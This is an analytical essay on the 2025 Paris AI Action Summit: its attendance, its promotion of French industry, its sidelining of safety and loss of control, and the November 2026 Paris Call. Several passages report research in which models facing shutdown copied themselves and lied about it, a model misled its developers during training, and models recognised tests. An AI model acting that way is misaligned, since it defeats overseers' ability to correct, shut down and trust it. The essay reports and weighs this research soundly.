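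| Event | Expected | Reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Science days | no forecast | more than 3,800 participants |
| Summit at the Grand Palais | almost 100 countries, and more than 1,000 people from companies and civil society | 28 heads of state and government, 468 company leaders and 500 civil society representatives |
| Business Day | more than 6,000 people | 4,200 people |
| Cyber crisis exercise | 250 to 300 people | more than 200 professionals, with 50 facilitators and observers |

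Attendance at the Grand Palais was close to expectations, but attendance at Business Day was about 30% below the forecast Maddyness had reported. The ministry's figures do not include the cultural weekend, so it is hard to judge how many members of the public the week reached, although explaining AI to them was one of its stated purposes.

Neither the ministry's memo nor the Cour des comptes' *La stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) gives a total cost in its account of the summit. The Cour des comptes, France's national audit office, examined all French AI policy since 2018. It tracked spending on the national strategy in some detail, including the €1.1 billion programmed for 2023 to 2025, but did not treat the summit as a separate item.

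The auditors called the summit a success that had confirmed France's leading role in international work on AI, citing the countries represented, the texts adopted and the initiatives launched. These are reasonable grounds for calling it a diplomatic success, but they do not show whether the initiatives worked. The auditors did most of their research between March and May 2025, when it was too early to tell.

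They were less impressed by the government's efforts to inform the public. They found that media coverage of the summit was heavy but brief, and that the state's most senior figures had spoken more about French excellence in AI than about the economic and social upheaval it would bring.

### The charge of industrial promotion

French commentators were already making a similar complaint while the summit was under way. Cafetech's *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre* compared the summit to Choose France, Macron's annual event for attracting foreign companies, and argued that a meeting officially devoted to AI in the public interest had turned into a vast promotional operation for France. Its main evidence was Macron's television interview on Sunday, the evening before the forum opened, in which he announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, mostly for data centres. Cafetech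 predicted that people would remember little besides this announcement.

The German non-profit AlgorithmWatch made a related criticism in *AI Action Summit in Paris*. It welcomed Current AI but objected to the "firework of initiatives" backed by millions and billions of euros, many of which seemed based on the assumption that the world needed more and bigger AI. The objection applied equally to the European Commission's plan to mobilise €200 billion and to Macron's announcement.

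The organisers had been open about their economic aims. Bouverot had told the deputies that putting France and Europe on the AI map was "a clear economic objective", and she called the summit an opportunity to promote French solutions and companies while working with allies. The AI Action Summit press kit has four pages on France's strengths in AI before it explains the summit's purpose. Chappaz later described greater French influence in the world as one of the summit's objectives. Business France, the state agency that promotes French companies abroad, subtitled its account of the summit "France, land of AI" (*Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*).

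The critics were right that the week promoted French industry, but wrong if they meant that this was a late change of plan. The promotion was most obvious on the last two days. At Business Day, for example, the planned panel on quantum computing consisted of executives from three French companies (Pasqal, CMA CGM and EDF) and the head of the French state's quantum strategy, with a Pasqal employee as moderator. Other parts of the programme were more international. The science conference had prominent foreign speakers, and the challenge teams included the German innovation agency SPRIN-D and India's CivicDataLab.

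On the eve of the summit, France announced €109 billion for its own AI infrastructure. A host country can reasonably use a summit to attract investment, and many do, but the announcement made France less convincing when it asked other governments to treat AI as a shared resource and worry about its energy use.

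## How much of the agenda was about safety

Seven months before the Paris meeting opened, some French official papers still called it a safety summit. The Ministère de l'économie's *Arrêté du 18 juillet 2024* (2024), an order lending the organisers a part-time budget adviser, calls it the "Sommet sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle" ("sécurité" covers both safety and security). Bouverot was already calling it the AI Action Summit that week, so the finance ministry was probably using an old name. But the order suggests that French officials first thought of the meeting as a third safety summit.

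### Why "safety" left the name

In July 2024, Tammy Haddad, host of the Washington AI Network podcast, asked Bouverot about the summit's new name. Bouverot said that safety tends to mean a focus on risks, which keeps people from being "on the front foot". She added that after two summits the organisers had to show they were "not just meeting to meet". The organisers could have sought concrete results without talking less about safety, by checking in public whether companies had kept the promises they made in Seoul.

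Her other remarks on the podcast explain the choice better. She asked what a summit about frontier models or red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) would mean to citizens around the world. She preferred to talk about detecting cancer, improving education and dealing with climate change.

She also thought risk depended on how people use AI. Haddad recorded the interview on the day of a large computer outage involving Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike. Bouverot said that chatbots were not critical systems, because losing access to one is annoying but does not delay a flight. She thought regulators should therefore look at particular uses, such as those in airlines. This approach is sensible for many harms, but it misses loss of control, where the danger comes from a model's own behaviour and could arise in any industry or inside the company that built the model.

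The new name worried people who work on AI safety. In *From Safety To Action*, Neuillé (2025) read the name as a sign of an agenda more focused on growth, and noted that France had tried to loosen the EU's AI Act because it feared the law would harm companies such as Mistral AI.

### Bletchley Park and Paris compared

Safety was the main subject at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration on the risks of frontier models, such as misuse by criminals and possible existential risks. Britain also announced an AI Safety Institute to study advanced models. Japan, South Korea and Canada launched their own institutes around the time of the Seoul summit, according to Neuillé.

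At the Paris summit, safety came under trust, one of five themes, which also covered subjects such as discrimination and the manipulation of information. Sessions ran in parallel, so anyone attending those on trust had to miss others. The agenda did not mention the possibility that an AI system could escape human control. The closest item was perhaps Apollo Research's stand on manipulation by advanced models.

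The French government took up these risks elsewhere. In May 2024, it issued a joint declaration with China that addressed AI safety and existential risks. In the week before the summit, it announced INESIA, a French equivalent of the British institute. It could hardly have thought the risks were imaginary, so the agenda probably reflects a judgement about what a summit was for.

### What the organisers kept

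The organisers kept two pieces of work from the earlier summits. One was Yoshua Bengio's International AI Safety Report of January 2025. The report, modelled on the United Nations' climate assessments, summarises research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI without recommending policies. Its backers included the UN, the European Union and the OECD.

The report's experts broadly agreed that the AI systems of the time were not capable enough to pose a risk of loss of control, but they disagreed widely about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but wanted governments to pay attention because the consequences could be severe. Bouverot wanted to work from scientific consensus, but on this risk there was consensus only about the systems of the time.

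The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul had promised to publish, by the Paris summit, a framework explaining how they would measure severe risks and when they would consider a risk intolerable. This made the summit the natural occasion to see which companies had met the deadline.

"There's already quite a lot of commitments for AI companies," Bouverot said shortly before the summit, and she planned to make the existing ones consistent with each other and with regulation. Haddad had suggested to her on the Washington AI Network podcast that no one checks voluntary commitments. Bouverot agreed, and proposed developing technical standards and publishing how well each company met them. She also wanted the results of most safety tests to be public, except those that concerned national security, partly because countries without a testing institute could not follow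 what was going on.

This was a good plan, but little of it happened in Paris. About ten of the sixteen original signatories had published a framework by the time the leaders met, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, though several did so only in the last week or so. Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, and the Chinese company Zhipu had not. Publication was also the easiest part of the commitments to verify, since outsiders could not easily tell whether a company was following its framework. The leaders' statement noted the commitments without assessing them, and the organisers do not seem to have published a comparison of the companies.

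Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank, had warned before the summit that "commitments without follow-ups might just be empty words." He wanted more signatories, especially in China, and stronger ways to hold them to account.

### The dispute over loss of control

Asked why the agenda left out loss of control, Bouverot replied, "There's no evidence of that risk today." She thought the Bletchley summit took place during "a bit of a science fiction moment", when tools such as ChatGPT were new and fascinated the public. She said her team could not solve everything and wanted to make AI more concrete.

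Some researchers had been making a similar case since Bletchley. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford and attended that summit, called its focus on existential risk "really problematic". Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, said this concern had drowned out many others and that talk of existential harm gave policymakers little they could do now. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, had made the point in London on the day the Bletchley summit opened, when she asked whether it was not existential for an elderly man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm.

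Mitchell's argument is the most useful of these because it does not depend on whether the risk is real. A government can already order an audit of an insurer's algorithm, but it is much less clear what most governments could do about a system that nobody has built yet.

Those who wanted more on safety could point to recent experiments. In December 2024, Apollo Research gave several leading models a fictional scenario in which they faced shutdown. Some, including OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude, tried to copy themselves to another server. When researchers asked why, the models sometimes lied, and often stuck to the lie under further questioning. In the same month, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research reported that a version of Claude had strategically misled its developers during training.

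Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said these were "exactly the things that people have been writing about for the last 10 years". He suspected France was downgrading safety to tell companies that it would not put obligations on them. Bengio thought recent research showed AI systems developing goals of their own, including self-preservation. He supported the organisers' aim of spreading AI's benefits more widely, but wanted governments to apply the precautionary principle, as they have done for human cloning, by taking preventive measures before scientists agree.

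Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement on the day it ended. He wanted international meetings to address security risks more fully, both from people who might use AI to make weapons and from autonomous systems themselves. Because his company was building such systems, he could follow their progress unusually closely, but he also had a commercial interest in how governments regulated them.

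Apollo's experiment showed that some models would try to escape human control under certain conditions. The scenario was artificial and the attempts failed, so it did not show that any existing system could succeed. Bouverot's phrase "no evidence" was too strong, though she would have been right to say that no AI system had yet escaped human control, or that none was yet able to.

The case for planning for the risk was good, and stronger than the case for preparing for many other disasters that governments plan for. Experts were divided, the possible harm was extreme, and several heads of AI companies expected human-level AI within a few years. Whether a summit of almost 100 countries was the place to do this planning is a separate question.

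The case for doing it at the summit was less clear. Most of the countries invited had no company building frontier models, and a meeting devoted to such models would have given their governments little to do except listen. To get around this, Anderljung suggested that countries receiving a share of AI's benefits, for example through shared resources, could promise in return to follow good safety practice. The proposal would have given poorer countries a part in safety work but put conditions on those least responsible for the danger. The companies and governments that mattered most did not need Current AI's help and could have ignored its terms.

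The organisers had good reasons for a broad agenda, but they should not have left out loss of control over AI. Many of the people who could do something about it were going to be in Paris anyway, and a single session would have taken very little time from the other themes.

### The argument since the summit

The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in February 2026, again concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but found them improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them, which made the tests less reliable and meant that a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Bouverot's remark therefore still held in part a year later, but the absence of evidence had become less reassuring.

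After Paris, the summit series moved further from its original focus on safety. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the Delhi summit of February 2026 shifted the organising idea from "AI safety" towards adoption and development. A speaker on a Carnegie Endowment podcast considered the network of safety institutes a real though incomplete achievement, but thought people were still not taking loss of control seriously enough.

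Macron, by contrast, urged the wealthy democracies to cooperate on regulating advanced AI at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026, as WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reported. Also at the summit, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for an "international forum". By September, AI companies were stepping up calls for a slowdown amid fears of a rogue takeover, according to Euronews' *AI makers step up calls for a slowdown* (2026).

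### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, Macron hosted a meeting on AI and security at the Élysée Palace, with many participants joining by video. The Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) presents it as a continuation of the Evian discussions. The leaders of eight other countries took part, along with the US Treasury secretary, the UN, the OECD, seven AI companies and researchers including Bengio. The meeting produced the "Paris Call for AI safety and security", whose full text is in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

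The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The risks they named included the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "model misalignment, including loss of control". They agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which is close to what Bouverot had wanted in July 2024.

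Developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways to shut them down, including during training and internal use. They also acknowledged the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's learned refusal to help with harmful requests. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Companies and governments jointly promised to share information about serious incidents and develop early warning systems.

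The text has gaps that favour developers. They promised to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to shut down only operations "within their control". Several signatories, including Mistral AI, publish their models' weights and cannot shut down other people's copies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration lacked means of enforcement, and that it set no shared limits on risk.

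The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) as signatories, along with ten companies and four civil society and research organisations, including Bengio's LawZero. A day later, the Dutch government's version had added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omitted one company, Sakana AI, without explanation. The nine remaining companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

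The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and India, which co-chaired the 2025 summit with France, is on neither list. Britain signed, though it had refused the 2025 statement. The Paris Call was much more specific about frontier models than that statement, but only nine governments backed it, compared with about sixty for the earlier text. This supports the view that a small meeting suits the subject better, although the two governments with the most influence over frontier developers still did not sign.

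Mistral's signature shows how little the Paris Call demanded in the short term. Six weeks earlier, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had dismissed the American safety debate as a cover for his rivals' negligence and said that Mistral would not slow down, according to *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026). The call does not require the company to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic soon went further than the call, and by 1 December they wanted limits on superintelligent AI, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (Euronews, 2026).

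The drafters credited several earlier efforts with preparing the ground, including the Seoul commitments, the Evian meeting and a UN Security Council meeting in September. They did not mention the AI Action Summit, which Macron had hosted in the same city 21 months earlier.

### Whether Bouverot has changed her mind

As Macron's envoy for AI, Bouverot may well have worked on the Paris Call, but her name does not appear in the text or among its signatories.

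Bouverot's earlier remarks give no sign that she had revised her view. In October 2025, she discussed harm to children, changes in jobs and Europe's dependence on foreign AI in Context's *Q&A* (2025). She wanted the coming French-hosted G7 to discuss protecting children. In Delhi on 20 February 2026, she turned to safety near the end of a speech mostly about cooperation with India. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale* (2026), she asks for stronger age checks and action against cyberbullying but does not mention loss of control. Less than nine months later, Macron signed a declaration that mentioned loss of control.
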